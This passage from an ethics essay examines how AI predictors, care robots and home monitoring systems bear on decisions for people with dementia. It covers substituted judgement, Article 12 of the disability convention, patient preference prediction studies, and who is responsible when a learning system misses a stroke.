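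Human carers face a version of the same problem. English law protects a carer who reasonably believes that a person lacks capacity and acts in that person's best interests, so the carer also judges whether the person lacks capacity. But the carer must first take reasonable steps to find out whether they do, other people can question the carer, and a court can overrule the carer's decision.

A system could have a similar check if it only reported what it had observed, such as two missed bills and one paid twice, and left the assessment to a person with nothing to gain from the result. The woman's objection should be enough to trigger a new assessment, and any authority the system receives should expire on a fixed date. The assessor also needs to see more than the evidence the system selected, because three mishandled bills are less alarming if the woman paid forty others correctly.

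### What should a substitute aim at?

If someone can't make a decision even with help, a substitute may have to make it. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the usual order of standards. The substitute should first follow the person's advance directive, a document recording her wishes. If there isn't one, the substitute should choose what she would have chosen, which is called substituted judgement. If too little is known about her preferences, the substitute should choose what is best for her.

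These standards can lead to different decisions. For example, a woman who was a vegetarian for fifty years and now has advanced dementia might reach for her neighbour's sausages when a robot brings lunch to her table. Under substituted judgement, the robot should probably not bring her any, because she would have refused them when she had capacity. Bringing her some may be in her best interests, though, if she has been losing weight and clearly enjoys them. English law doesn't separate the two standards completely, since anyone working out her best interests must consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

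A third standard is Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make legally recognised decisions, whereas decision-making capacity is a mental ability. States must give people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity, with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences".

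### The dispute over Article 12

In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 strictly, concluding that states may not take away a person's legal capacity because her decision-making ability is poor, even for a single decision. It called on states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. Substitute decision-making includes guardianship, in which a court typically gives someone else authority over a person's affairs. The committee said that if people cannot find out what someone wants despite significant efforts, they should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than her best interests.

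The committee's general comments are influential but do not bind states, and several governments read Article 12 differently. When Canada ratified the convention in 2010, it reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. Australia had already declared that it understood the convention to allow such arrangements as a last resort. The Netherlands made a similar declaration in 2016, after the committee published its view. Peru moved towards the committee's position in 2018 by replacing guardianship for disabled adults with support, though a judge can still appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express their will at all.

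Scholars disagree too. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues, in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015), argue that the committee's interpretation threatens other rights of people with mental disabilities, including the rights to health and life. Under that interpretation, a person in a severe crisis might refuse treatment she would otherwise want, and nobody could act for her. Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake defend the support model in *Legislating personhood* (2014). They accept that someone must sometimes decide for a person whose wishes remain unknown, but would require that helper to base the decision on what the person's will and preferences might be.

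Critics can reply that this is substitute decision-making under another name. For a patient in a coma, the name makes little practical difference to who decides. But it still affects which reasons count, because a helper who is interpreting the patient's will cannot overrule it for the sake of her health.

The vegetarian's case is harder, because her will and her preferences seem to conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler (2019) distinguishes a person's will, meaning her deeply held and fairly stable values, from the preferences she expresses at a given moment, and would usually give priority to her will. On his view, the robot should offer her something else. But someone has to decide whether her fifty years of vegetarianism still reflect her will, and if they wrongly decide that they do, she is denied a pleasure for the sake of a belief she no longer has.

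Under the committee's interpretation, it is unacceptable for a machine to take over someone's decisions because they have failed a capacity test, even if it decides well. The machine could count as support if it helps them understand and express a choice, but they would have to be free to reject it, since the committee holds that people may refuse or end support at any time.

### Predicting what a patient would want

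Substituted judgement depends on a fact, what the person would have chosen, and relatives often get it wrong. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients stated which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with considerably higher accuracy.

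*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), a follow-up, tested a rule based on opinion surveys, with no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was about as accurate as surrogates (78.5 per cent against 78.4 per cent). These scenarios were probably easier than average, since surrogates did better in them than in the full review.

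According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a more detailed predictor in 2014. It would use characteristics associated with treatment preferences, such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that respecting a patient's autonomy requires basing decisions on her own values, not on statistics about people like her. If 90 per cent of similar patients would refuse a ventilator, the predictor would be wrong for the other 10 per cent.

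*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes to meet this objection with a model of the individual patient. Developers would start with a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They would then fine-tune it, or train it further, on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. While she still had capacity, she could also answer questions about treatment or play games that make her choose between outcomes, such as a longer life and less pain. Relatives could add information later.

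Some of this material is more relevant to medical choices than the rest, so developers could give a health questionnaire more influence than a shopping history by training the model on it more often. The model would then predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to reach the decision, and how certain she would be. She might, for instance, mildly prefer to avoid a feeding tube but care much more that her husband and daughter agree.

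In a reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report that their prototype of the proposed system is still unfinished, but that another team's similar predictor was up to 70.6 per cent accurate. This is close to the 68 per cent for human surrogates, though the two figures come from different questions and different people.

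Nobody can directly check a prediction of what a patient who has lost capacity would want. A patient in a coma can't confirm it, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Researchers therefore have to test predictors on people who have capacity, usually with hypothetical questions.

### Why accuracy does not give authority

Even if a predictor became far more accurate and was right 95 per cent of the time, it wouldn't follow that it should decide for the patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. An accurate predictor only helps answer the question. Someone must still accept the moral claim for this patient and give a person or system the authority to act on the answer.

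Predicting a person's choices accurately does not give a system the right to make them. If it did, the system could also decide for people who still have capacity. But a programme that could predict a woman's vote almost perfectly would have no right to vote for her, and a husband who always knows what his wife will order still shouldn't order for her without being asked. A system's authority to decide for someone who has lost capacity has to come from something else, such as that person's earlier consent or a court's decision.

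*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported using predictors of patients' preferences. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests, so a better guess about the patient's preferences would not have helped them. A major theme was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

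Patients may be less attached to having relatives decide. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8 per cent still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. This weakens the case for relatives where their authority rests on knowing the patient best, but it doesn't give that authority to a program that predicts patients' wishes more accurately. Earp and colleagues would leave legal authority with the surrogates who already have it.

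A patient could give a predictor authority by consenting to it in advance. Her consent would carry more weight if she had tested the predictor on questions she could answer herself and knew what information it used. She might let it use her answers to a medical questionnaire but not her social media posts from her twenties.

### Training a proxy in advance

For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) held four workshops in Singapore in which 15 people trained an AI agent to speak for them in advance care planning, the process of recording wishes for future medical care. Participants were aged 41 to 68, and most had close experience of serious illness, their own or someone else's. Six could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

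Participants first told the agent which activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), an attempt to restart the heart and breathing, in each of five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life when relatives disagree. They saw the agent's recommendation and reasons only afterwards, and could correct them before the next round. The training was partly simulated because the researchers added the answers from the latest round to a general language model's instructions instead of retraining the model.

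After reading the agent's reasons, participants agreed with it in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. Its recommendation matched their own earlier choice in only 56 cases, or about 75 per cent. In nine of the other 19, they accepted the recommendation even though it was the opposite of what they had chosen.

Personalisation may also have contributed less than these figures suggest. A rule that gave everyone the group's most common answer in each situation would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, though nobody would know beforehand which answers were most common.

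The nine changes of mind could mean that the agent helped people understand their own values. One participant felt that it gave her words for her feelings. The changes could also mean that a fluent explanation persuaded people who were unsure. In that case, if the agent later used their revised answers to speak for them, it would partly be reporting preferences it had created. Another participant found the agent too agreeable and wanted it to challenge him more.

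Participants were willing to hand over much of the preparation to an agent. They wanted it to explain difficult situations, ask about their values, remember their answers and help them raise the subject with ageing parents. Several also wanted it to defend their wishes against relatives. One woman preferred the agent to doctors, who she believed would have to attempt CPR, and to relatives who might want her kept alive no matter what. A man recalled panicking in his mother's last hours and going against her wish for a quiet death.

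Participants disagreed about who should make the final decision. Some thought an agent could decide if no one else was available, while one man said the decision was too painful for a "bot" to make. One woman trusted the agent because she had trained it, but she still wanted a human witness. Others expected doctors or relatives to have the final say.

Sim and colleagues favour a middle position, in which the agent acts as an advocate and presents a patient's earlier choices and reasons to the people deciding for her. Such an advocate could have helped the man whose mother was dying by reminding him and the doctor of her wish. It works less well when a patient's reasons no longer fit the situation. One participant wanted CPR in most cases only so that her children would know they had tried to save her. If her children came to accept her death, an agent that kept repeating her instruction would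 defeat her purpose.

### When she refuses the technology

A person with dementia may reject the machine itself, for example by pulling off a fall detector or telling a robot to leave. Nordgren thinks carers should normally accept the refusal. The person may have understood the device and disliked it, as other people do. She may also be objecting to a carer who speaks to her as if she were a child, or to the invasion of her privacy.

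Nordgren lists eight ways carers can respond if they think they shouldn't accept the refusal. They can adapt the information to her, rephrase the question, give reasons, present the choice more attractively, offer a reward, appeal to a doctor's authority, deceive her or coerce her. He would allow more pressure for food, washing and medicine than for assistive technology, because most devices are useful but not essential to health.

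Even so, he thinks deception might be justified for someone with severe dementia who falls very often. A carer could have sensors built into a new floor and tell her only that the floor is nicer. But he doubts that hiding a GPS tracker in a person's shoes could be justified, since someone could walk with them instead. The hidden sensors are more troubling than a single lie, because they monitor her every day and she can't object to monitoring she doesn't know about.

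The 13 participants in Köhler's group discussions, two of whom had dementia, were warier of influence. They thought people should be able to refuse a device's help even at some cost to their safety, and opposed subtle steering of their choices. They also asked who would switch off a device if its user refused it. Köhler and colleagues suggest that people settle this in advance, while they can still understand the technology. A woman could decide, for example, that if the robot frightens her on three days in a week, her daughter should disconnect it.

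A person's distress should still matter even if she agreed to the robot earlier. Someone who once welcomed a robot may now mistake it for a stranger in her bedroom. The robot should leave when she tells it to, and a human can find out later whether she objected to the robot, its voice or the time of day. If the robot decides for itself that her "no" is only a symptom, its reasoning is circular again.

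### Can a robot sustain relational autonomy?

Relational autonomy is self-determination that a person's relationships help to uphold. A woman who can no longer explain why music matters to her may still live by her own values if her son remembers and takes her to concerts. In *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, Kropf (2025) asks whether a robot could play part of this role, mainly in early dementia. He identifies three tasks for those around her: finding out what she wants, acting on her wishes to help preserve her autonomy, and being able to justify what they do.

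Kropf thinks robots can help with the first two. A robot can ask what she would like, notice some of her gestures, and tell a nurse that she needs the toilet. It can walk beside her, though the robots he discusses cannot support her if she stumbles. It can also answer the same question a hundred times without becoming impatient, whereas a tired carer might start avoiding her.

A carer who wants a person to take a shower will eventually give up for the day, but a robot could keep rephrasing the request until the person agrees. Limiting how often the robot may ask would protect the person better than relying on them to keep refusing.

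The third task, justifying a decision, is harder. Kropf grants that robots may not be able to do this fully, because what looks like a robot's reason comes from its programming. A robot can report that it took a woman for a walk down a corridor because she asked. If her son objects that she has always hated that corridor, he needs someone who can reconsider the decision and either explain why it was right or admit that it was wrong.

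The most promising use of a robot may be to keep her in touch with the people who know her. It could help her phone her son, show him what she has enjoyed that week, or remind a new carer that she likes company at breakfast. Participants in Köhler's study wanted technology to free time for personal contact, not replace it, and thought that people who got lost would rather ask a passer-by or call a relative than use a device. If her son visits less because of the robot, it could weaken the relationships her autonomy depends on, even if it answers all her requests.

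### Helping, advising or replacing

These uses give a machine three possible roles in a decision.

| Role | What the machine might do | Who decides | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the person express herself | Show pictures of two meals and ask again when she is more alert | She does | Its choice of options or wording steers her |
| Advising the human substitute | Tell her son what she would probably have wanted, and how uncertain this is | Her son | He accepts the prediction without questioning it |
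| Replacing the substitute | Choose a treatment or meal and arrange it | The machine | Nobody has considered whether the choice is right for her |

Helping the person express a choice should come first, because it may make a substitute decision-maker unnecessary. Someone who can't answer "What would you like for lunch?" may be able to point to one of two plates. The help must stop short of answering for them, and a system that treats a brief glance at one plate as an order has begun to do that.

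A predictor's advice can help a relative even when the two are about equally accurate. Suppose a son and a predictor answer yes-or-no questions about his mother's wishes. He is right 68 per cent of the time, the predictor is right 70.6 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they will be right about 84 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the predictor will be right only 53 per cent of the time, so the son has little reason to defer to it. In practice, they may both fail on the same difficult questions, which would make their agreement less reassuring. But disagreement would still be a good reason for him to look at the evidence again or talk to her friends.

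He can do this only if the predictor shows its evidence and its uncertainty. Earp and colleagues warn that a language model's answers can sound very confident regardless of the evidence for them. A son who is exhausted and afraid of making the wrong choice may welcome an answer that seems to come from his mother.

The case for replacing a human substitute with a predictor is strongest for people who have nobody, like some of the participants in Singapore, because the alternative may be a public guardian who has never met them. But the guardian could use the same predictor as an adviser, and could also visit the person, notice that the prediction doesn't fit, and answer to a court.

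Some delegation to the machine is still reasonable. If a woman's advance directive clearly refuses CPR in her current situation, a system that finds the document and sends it to the hospital is carrying out her decision. If the directive doesn't cover the situation, a system that infers her answer is making a decision itself, and a human substitute should review it. For small daily choices, such as which soup to serve, a substitute could let the robot choose from meals she is known to like, as long as someone regularly eats with her and notices if she starts leaving them uneaten.

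## Who is responsible when the system makes the choice?

If a robot is allowed to choose a woman's soup on the condition that someone eats with her and notices what she leaves, that companion has a new duty. He is responsible for watching how much she eats, even if nothing goes wrong. If she loses ten kilos and nobody notices, her family will ask who is to blame, which is a different sense of responsibility.

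Being responsible for a task means having a duty beforehand, while blame concerns a harm that has already happened. A nurse can be responsible for a patient who dies without being to blame for the death, if nobody could have detected the cause. A visitor who unplugs a fall alarm to charge his phone can be to blame for what follows, although he was never in charge of the alarm. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that more complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible.

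Blame usually requires control and knowledge. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that someone is responsible only if he knows the facts surrounding his action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Ignorance is a poor excuse if it comes from carelessness. A carer who never reads a patient's notes can't defend himself by saying he didn't know about her allergy.

### One stroke and two systems

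Suppose a woman of 80 lives alone, 300 kilometres from her daughter. A care company rents her a home system, sends someone to install it, and sends a paid carer every morning at eight. One day she sits down in her armchair at one in the afternoon and has a stroke at two. She can't speak or stand, and the carer finds her the next morning. Doctors can usually give clot-dissolving drugs only in the first four and a half hours after a stroke, so she has lost that chance of a better recovery.

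In one version of the story, the system has a timer and should call the woman's daughter if the woman sits in the chair for three hours without getting up. It would have called at four o'clock, but the installer typed 30 instead of 3, so the timer would not have run out until seven the following evening.

In the other version, the woman has asked the system to call her daughter if she seems ill. The system judges this from the chair, her breathing, the time of day and her habits. It has learned that she naps after lunch. Over the winter her naps grew from 40 minutes to three hours because her heart was failing, and on some evenings she slept in the chair until morning. The system came to treat this as normal. On the day of the stroke, it detected that she was still and breathing steadily at her usual nap time, and classed her as asleep.

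The same people have duties in both versions, but the duties differ.

| Person | With the timer | With the system that judges |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Agree to the three-hour limit | Say what she wants the system to watch for and how many false alarms she will accept |
| Her daughter | Answer the call | Answer the call, and mention changes she notices, such as tiredness |
| Paid carer | Report visible faults | Also report changes in the woman's health to someone who can correct the system |
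| Installer | Enter the right number and test the timer | Place the sensors and test that a call goes through |
| Care company | Check the installer's work and arrange a second contact | Also decide how much to leave to the system, compare its judgements with her health, and take the decision back if necessary |
| Maker | Build a reliable timer that warns of unlikely settings | Test the system on people who are ill, say what it misses, and show what it has learned |

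Blame for the wrong timer setting is fairly easy to assign. The installer set the timer and could have read the number back before he left. The company shares the blame if it never checks its installers' work, and so does the maker if its screen accepted 30 hours without a warning. The woman and her daughter had good reason to believe the limit was three hours.

Matthias describes how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The maker specifies in an operating manual what a device will do in normal use, and this passes control of the device to the operator. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

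When the system judges how long is too long, the installer doesn't set a time limit. The limit depends instead on how engineers trained the system and on what it learned in the user's living room.

One of the company's new duties is to decide how much discretion to give the system. For instance, the company could let the system ring before three hours had passed if something looked wrong, but never let it wait longer. The system would still have misclassified the stroke as a nap, but it would have rung at four.

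Someone also has to watch for drift, the gradual change in what the system treats as normal. Suppose a system rings when a nap lasts twice the past month's average. In the autumn, when the woman's naps averaged 40 minutes, it would have rung at 2.20, twenty minutes after the stroke. By the end of the winter, she was sicker and her naps averaged three hours, so it would have rung at seven, half an hour too late for the drugs.

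No one who knows her can easily see this happening. The carer comes only in the morning, and her daughter hears over the phone that she is tired. The company has the record of her naps but doesn't know about her heart. Everyone can do what they were asked and still miss the change unless the company gives one person the job of putting these facts together.

The last new duty is deciding when to withdraw the system's authority. Burzagli asks who can check that a person's condition calls for a system that makes its own decisions, and who must check that those decisions are appropriate. She adds that people's conditions can improve as well as worsen, so one check at installation is not enough. A new diagnosis, a stay in hospital or a missed emergency should prompt a review. The woman's heart failure was a good reason to go back to a timer, at least until someone had tested the system's decisions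 for people with that illness.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

If someone neglected these new duties, the family can blame that person. But some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. Matthias gives the example of a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The maker did not program it to gallop, and the parents did not teach it to.

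Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought that if such a weapon chose to attack the wrong people, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer, and pointless to blame the weapon, which cannot suffer punishment. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

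Together, the two papers suggest this argument:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns during use can act in ways that its makers did not choose and could not predict.
3. Its operator can't always predict or supervise it either, because it has more information than she does, works too fast, or is there because no human is available.
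4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. Therefore, some harms caused by such machines leave nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so he expects the gap to widen.

Mansouri and colleagues would reject the fourth step because they assign all responsibility to the robot if it is autonomous. But they define an autonomous robot as one that is not under the direct influence of programs, programmers or operators, and no home system fits that definition. Blaming the system would also do nothing for the woman, and the people who could have prevented the harm would escape criticism.

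Matthias argues convincingly that a human expert cannot verify every result, because people build some of these machines for places that have no expert. The woman's living room is such a place, since she would not have needed the system if somebody could have sat with her every afternoon.

The argument is weaker when it infers a lack of control from unpredictability. Engineers could not have known that the system would mistake a particular woman's stroke for a nap on a particular afternoon. But they could have foreseen that a system that learns habits might learn a decline in health as a habit, and they could have tested for it. People often blame others for taking foreseeable risks. They blame a man who drives with worn brakes and hits a child, even if he did not foresee which child he would hit.

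Matthias accepts in a footnote that makers may be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers, but he treats this as a separate issue. It may be the issue that matters most to the woman's family. He also says that statistics about a machine's performance don't settle who is responsible, because they can't rule out a particular error. But even if a maker can't rule out a particular error, the family can blame it for keeping quiet when it knows that its system misses one stroke in five.

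A narrower gap remains. Suppose the maker tested the system on people with heart failure and published the results, and the company reviewed the woman's naps every week, but the system still classified the stroke as sleep. It would be hard to blame anyone. Matthias himself notes that when an accident is no one's fault, society normally shares the cost through taxes and insurance, so harm without blame is not new. But if a carer sitting with her had made the same mistake, the family could have asked him whether he was paying attention, whereas here they can only question people who were elsewhere about decisions made months earlier.

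### Does a gap matter?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides writers on responsibility gaps into those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who are concerned. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, doubts that they exist. He treats moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process, so he doesn't think new technology puts it out of reach. After the stroke, for example, the family, the company and the maker could work out who should watch for drift in future. This would protect the next resident, but it is less clear that it would give the woman someone who was responsible on the day, which she might want.

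In a 2022 paper on responsibility gaps, Peter Königs asks those who believe in them to explain more precisely when such gaps occur and why they would be bad. A common fear is that makers will become careless if nobody can blame them. This fear seems exaggerated here, because a clear duty to review the nap records would improve safety more than finding a culprit afterwards, and the law can sometimes make a company pay without proof that it was at fault.

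Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People often face choices in which every option wrongs someone, and leaving such a choice to a machine can spare them the burden. Suppose a care home has one night nurse and two residents call for help at once. If a system decides which room she visits first, she may find it easier to live with the result. But the care home may also use the system as an excuse for having only one nurse. Danaher's argument also doesn't apply to phoning the daughter at four o'clock, because that would have wronged nobody.

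In a more recent reply, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that harms caused by AI leave too many responsible people, not too few. He is concerned with being answerable, meaning that others can rightly ask someone to explain and justify what she did. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a prior duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

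Kiener takes his main example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener's explanation draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when we fail to do something we had a reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Since the driver can no longer protect the child, the next best thing includes answering to the parents.

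When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, Kiener identifies several groups who might be responsible in place of a driver, including software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. Similarly, suppose a woman has a stroke and her assistive system treats three hours of stillness as normal. Sympathy from the engineers and managers at the company that made it would not be enough. She would have a right to ask them why this happened, even if they had taken every reasonable care.

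This is compatible with a gap in blame, because Matthias asks whom it is fair to blame and Kiener asks who owes an answer. It helps the family, who may want an honest account more than someone to blame. But Kiener's condition is harder to apply to a call that was never made. Nobody caused the stroke, and whether an engineer caused the delay depends on whether it was her job to prevent it. Kiener also accepts that having many responsible people is difficult to deal with in practice. If the woman asks six people for an explanation, each may refer her to the others.

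### Tracking and tracing

Other philosophers focus on preventing the gap. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the debate about weapons, in which many states and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it. They argue that a human who is there only to press a button may not be in control, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

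Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To test this, we have to ask what it would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

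The woman wanted her system to leave her alone if she was asleep and to call if she was seriously ill. For months it left her alone while she slept, which made it look reliable. But it relied on stillness, steady breathing and the time of day, which can be the same after a stroke. It would have classed her as asleep either way, so it did not track the difference she cared about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can also improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings. If a neighbour came for tea at four every day, much less would depend on the system classing her correctly.

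Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail in an army. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

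A care company could fail in the same way. The engineers know that the system may mistake signs of illness for a habit, but they assume the company is watching for this. The manager knows that families will hold her responsible, but she knows the system only from its brochure. Each has only half of what tracing requires, and neither has a reason to check the woman's naps. Having the engineers train the manager might help more than adding another signature to the contract.

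Users and operators also have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare them to a pilot, who should check the aircraft before he is locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision. The pilot has to rely on mechanics and engineers for much of this check, so if it fails because of them, responsibility traces back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. A line on the company's screen such as "usual nap: 3 hours, up from 40 minutes" would have made the check easy.

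A system can be under meaningful human control and still be bad. If the company deliberately made the system slow to ring to save money on false alarms, the system would closely follow the company's reasons. The company would be in control and clearly to blame.

Researchers also disagree about what control requires. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* found no consistent set of conditions in the literature, although 17 of the works it reviewed mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds that the relevant reasons may not determine what a system should do. The woman has reasons to want both undisturbed naps and quick help, but these don't determine whether the system should wake her after one hour or two. Someone has to choose, and tracing at least requires a person who knows they will have to answer for the choice.

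### When relatives take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure over which she had little control. The term refers to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Many accounts of these accidents focused on the errors of the operators and pilots.

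Relatives who receive alerts can end up in the same position. Suppose the system sent the daughter a message at three o'clock on the day of the stroke: "Your mother is resting. No action needed." She read it in a meeting and put her phone away. The company now has a record that it informed a family member an hour after the stroke and that she did nothing.

The daughter had very little control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists problems that human supervisors of automated systems often face, including incomplete information, too little time, and a presentation that steers them towards one conclusion. The daughter could not see her mother, and she had received a message that all was well. Even an unanswered call would have been consistent with a nap.

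*Remote Technologies and Filial Obligations at a Distance* (Tian, Jotterand and Wangmo, 2023) presents a case inspired by an interview with a migrant caring for a parent abroad. Mrs Yana lives in Switzerland with her husband and two children. Her father, Mr Zan, is 77 and lives alone on another continent, and she can visit him only once a year. She gave him a device that measures his heart rate and calls an ambulance if he falls. After a bad fall, he also agreed to sensors and cameras in his home. One afternoon her screen shows him collapsing, apparently with a heart problem. She calls an ambulance and then has to watch him lying there until it comes.

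Mrs Yana did everything she could, but if the ambulance came too late she might still feel that she had failed him. Tian and colleagues cite research in which people caring from a distance reported guilt, helplessness and anxiety, sometimes more than carers who lived nearby. Monitoring can make these feelings worse because it gives relatives more to check and lets them witness emergencies they can't do anything about. Tian and colleagues suggest that some parents may prefer not to send emergency alerts to their children. They also cite a warning that paying for the technology gives relatives no extra right to interfere with the older person's autonomy, so a daughter can take on new duties without gaining more say in her parent's decisions.

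Some relatives do deserve blame. If the woman's daughter had agreed to answer urgent alerts, knew what they meant, and then muted them for a month without telling anyone, she would have given up control she actually had. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on what she had agreed to do, what information the message contained and what she could have done about it, not just on whether she received it.

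The paid carer also risks being blamed. He may have to tick a box every morning to confirm that the system is working, but the green light he checks doesn't show whether the system has changed what it counts as a normal afternoon. His tick might later look like approval of that change.

The company can prevent much of this by agreeing in advance who answers which alerts, how quickly, and whom to alert next if that person doesn't respond. The messages should also distinguish what the system has measured from what it has inferred. A message such as "She has been sitting still for two hours and may be asleep" would have given the daughter a reason to ask a neighbour to knock.

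### The person who chose to delegate

The woman chose the system herself. Suppose the company offered her the timer and she refused it, because she likes long films and didn't want her daughter to get a call in the middle of one. She knew that a system that used its judgement would disturb her less but might miss something. Is she partly responsible for what happened?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He knows the result will be random, so he can't blame the coin and has to accept that others will hold him accountable for the outcome. The woman is in a similar position regarding the risk she knew about. It was her decision to make when she accepted a greater chance of a missed emergency in return for quieter afternoons.

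A woman who has just had a stroke can be responsible for having taken a risk without deserving reproach. Reproaching her would be cruel, and some people would find it cruel even to call her responsible. But plenty of people live alone or climb mountains, and we don't consider them foolish or refuse to rescue them. Her choice doesn't reduce anyone's duty to help her now.

Denying that the user has any responsibility can be disrespectful. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* Matthias cites, contrasted two ways of regarding people. We can treat someone as a person whose choices we may resent, praise or be grateful for, or as someone to manage or cure. Relatives who say that the poor woman can't have known what she was doing are taking the second attitude. If they are right, it is hard to see why they should respect her choice of system, or her next choice. Disabled people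 often face this attitude, sometimes from people who mean to be kind.

Her responsibility has limits, though. She accepted only the risks she knew about, which didn't include those the maker had concealed. If the maker promised in its brochure that the system would recognise a stroke, she didn't agree to a system that couldn't. She also needed reasonable alternatives. If the company had offered her only this system or a nursing home, we could infer little from her agreement about which risks she was willing to take. And she couldn't be expected to notice that the system had adapted to her failing health, because it did so while she was asleep.

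Her responsibility is different if the system harms someone else. Suppose the software agent that answers her messages sends her neighbour a rude refusal in her name. She may not be to blame if she had no reason to expect it. But she let the agent write for her, so on Kiener's account she may owe the neighbour an explanation and an apology even if she did nothing wrong. If her daughter insists on apologising for her, she may feel that her daughter has taken charge of her friendship as well as of correcting the mistake.

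The same applies when things go well. If the agent fills in a benefits claim and she gets the money she is entitled to, she has managed her own affairs with a machine's help, much as a company director does with an assistant's help. People who don't hold her responsible for any of the failures will find it hard to give her credit for that.

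## What does the law require before a machine may decide?

If a software agent files a benefits claim or orders cat food for a user, the benefits office or shop needs to know whether the claim or order is legally the user's. Sometimes it is also unclear whether anyone had the right to let the agent act.

Burzagli writes that in law no system can replace a person's decision except in an emergency. She leaves open whether the law distinguishes a system that proposes an action and asks the user to confirm it from one that asks permission to perform it. She cites no statute for the emergency exception, and no single law contains it. Product law governs what manufacturers may sell, while the law of consent, capacity and agency governs who may decide for a person.

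### Emergencies excuse people, not machines

In Italy, where Burzagli works, Law 219 of 2017 forbids medical treatment without the patient's free and informed consent unless a statute provides otherwise. In an emergency, doctors give the necessary care but must respect the patient's wishes if they can learn them.

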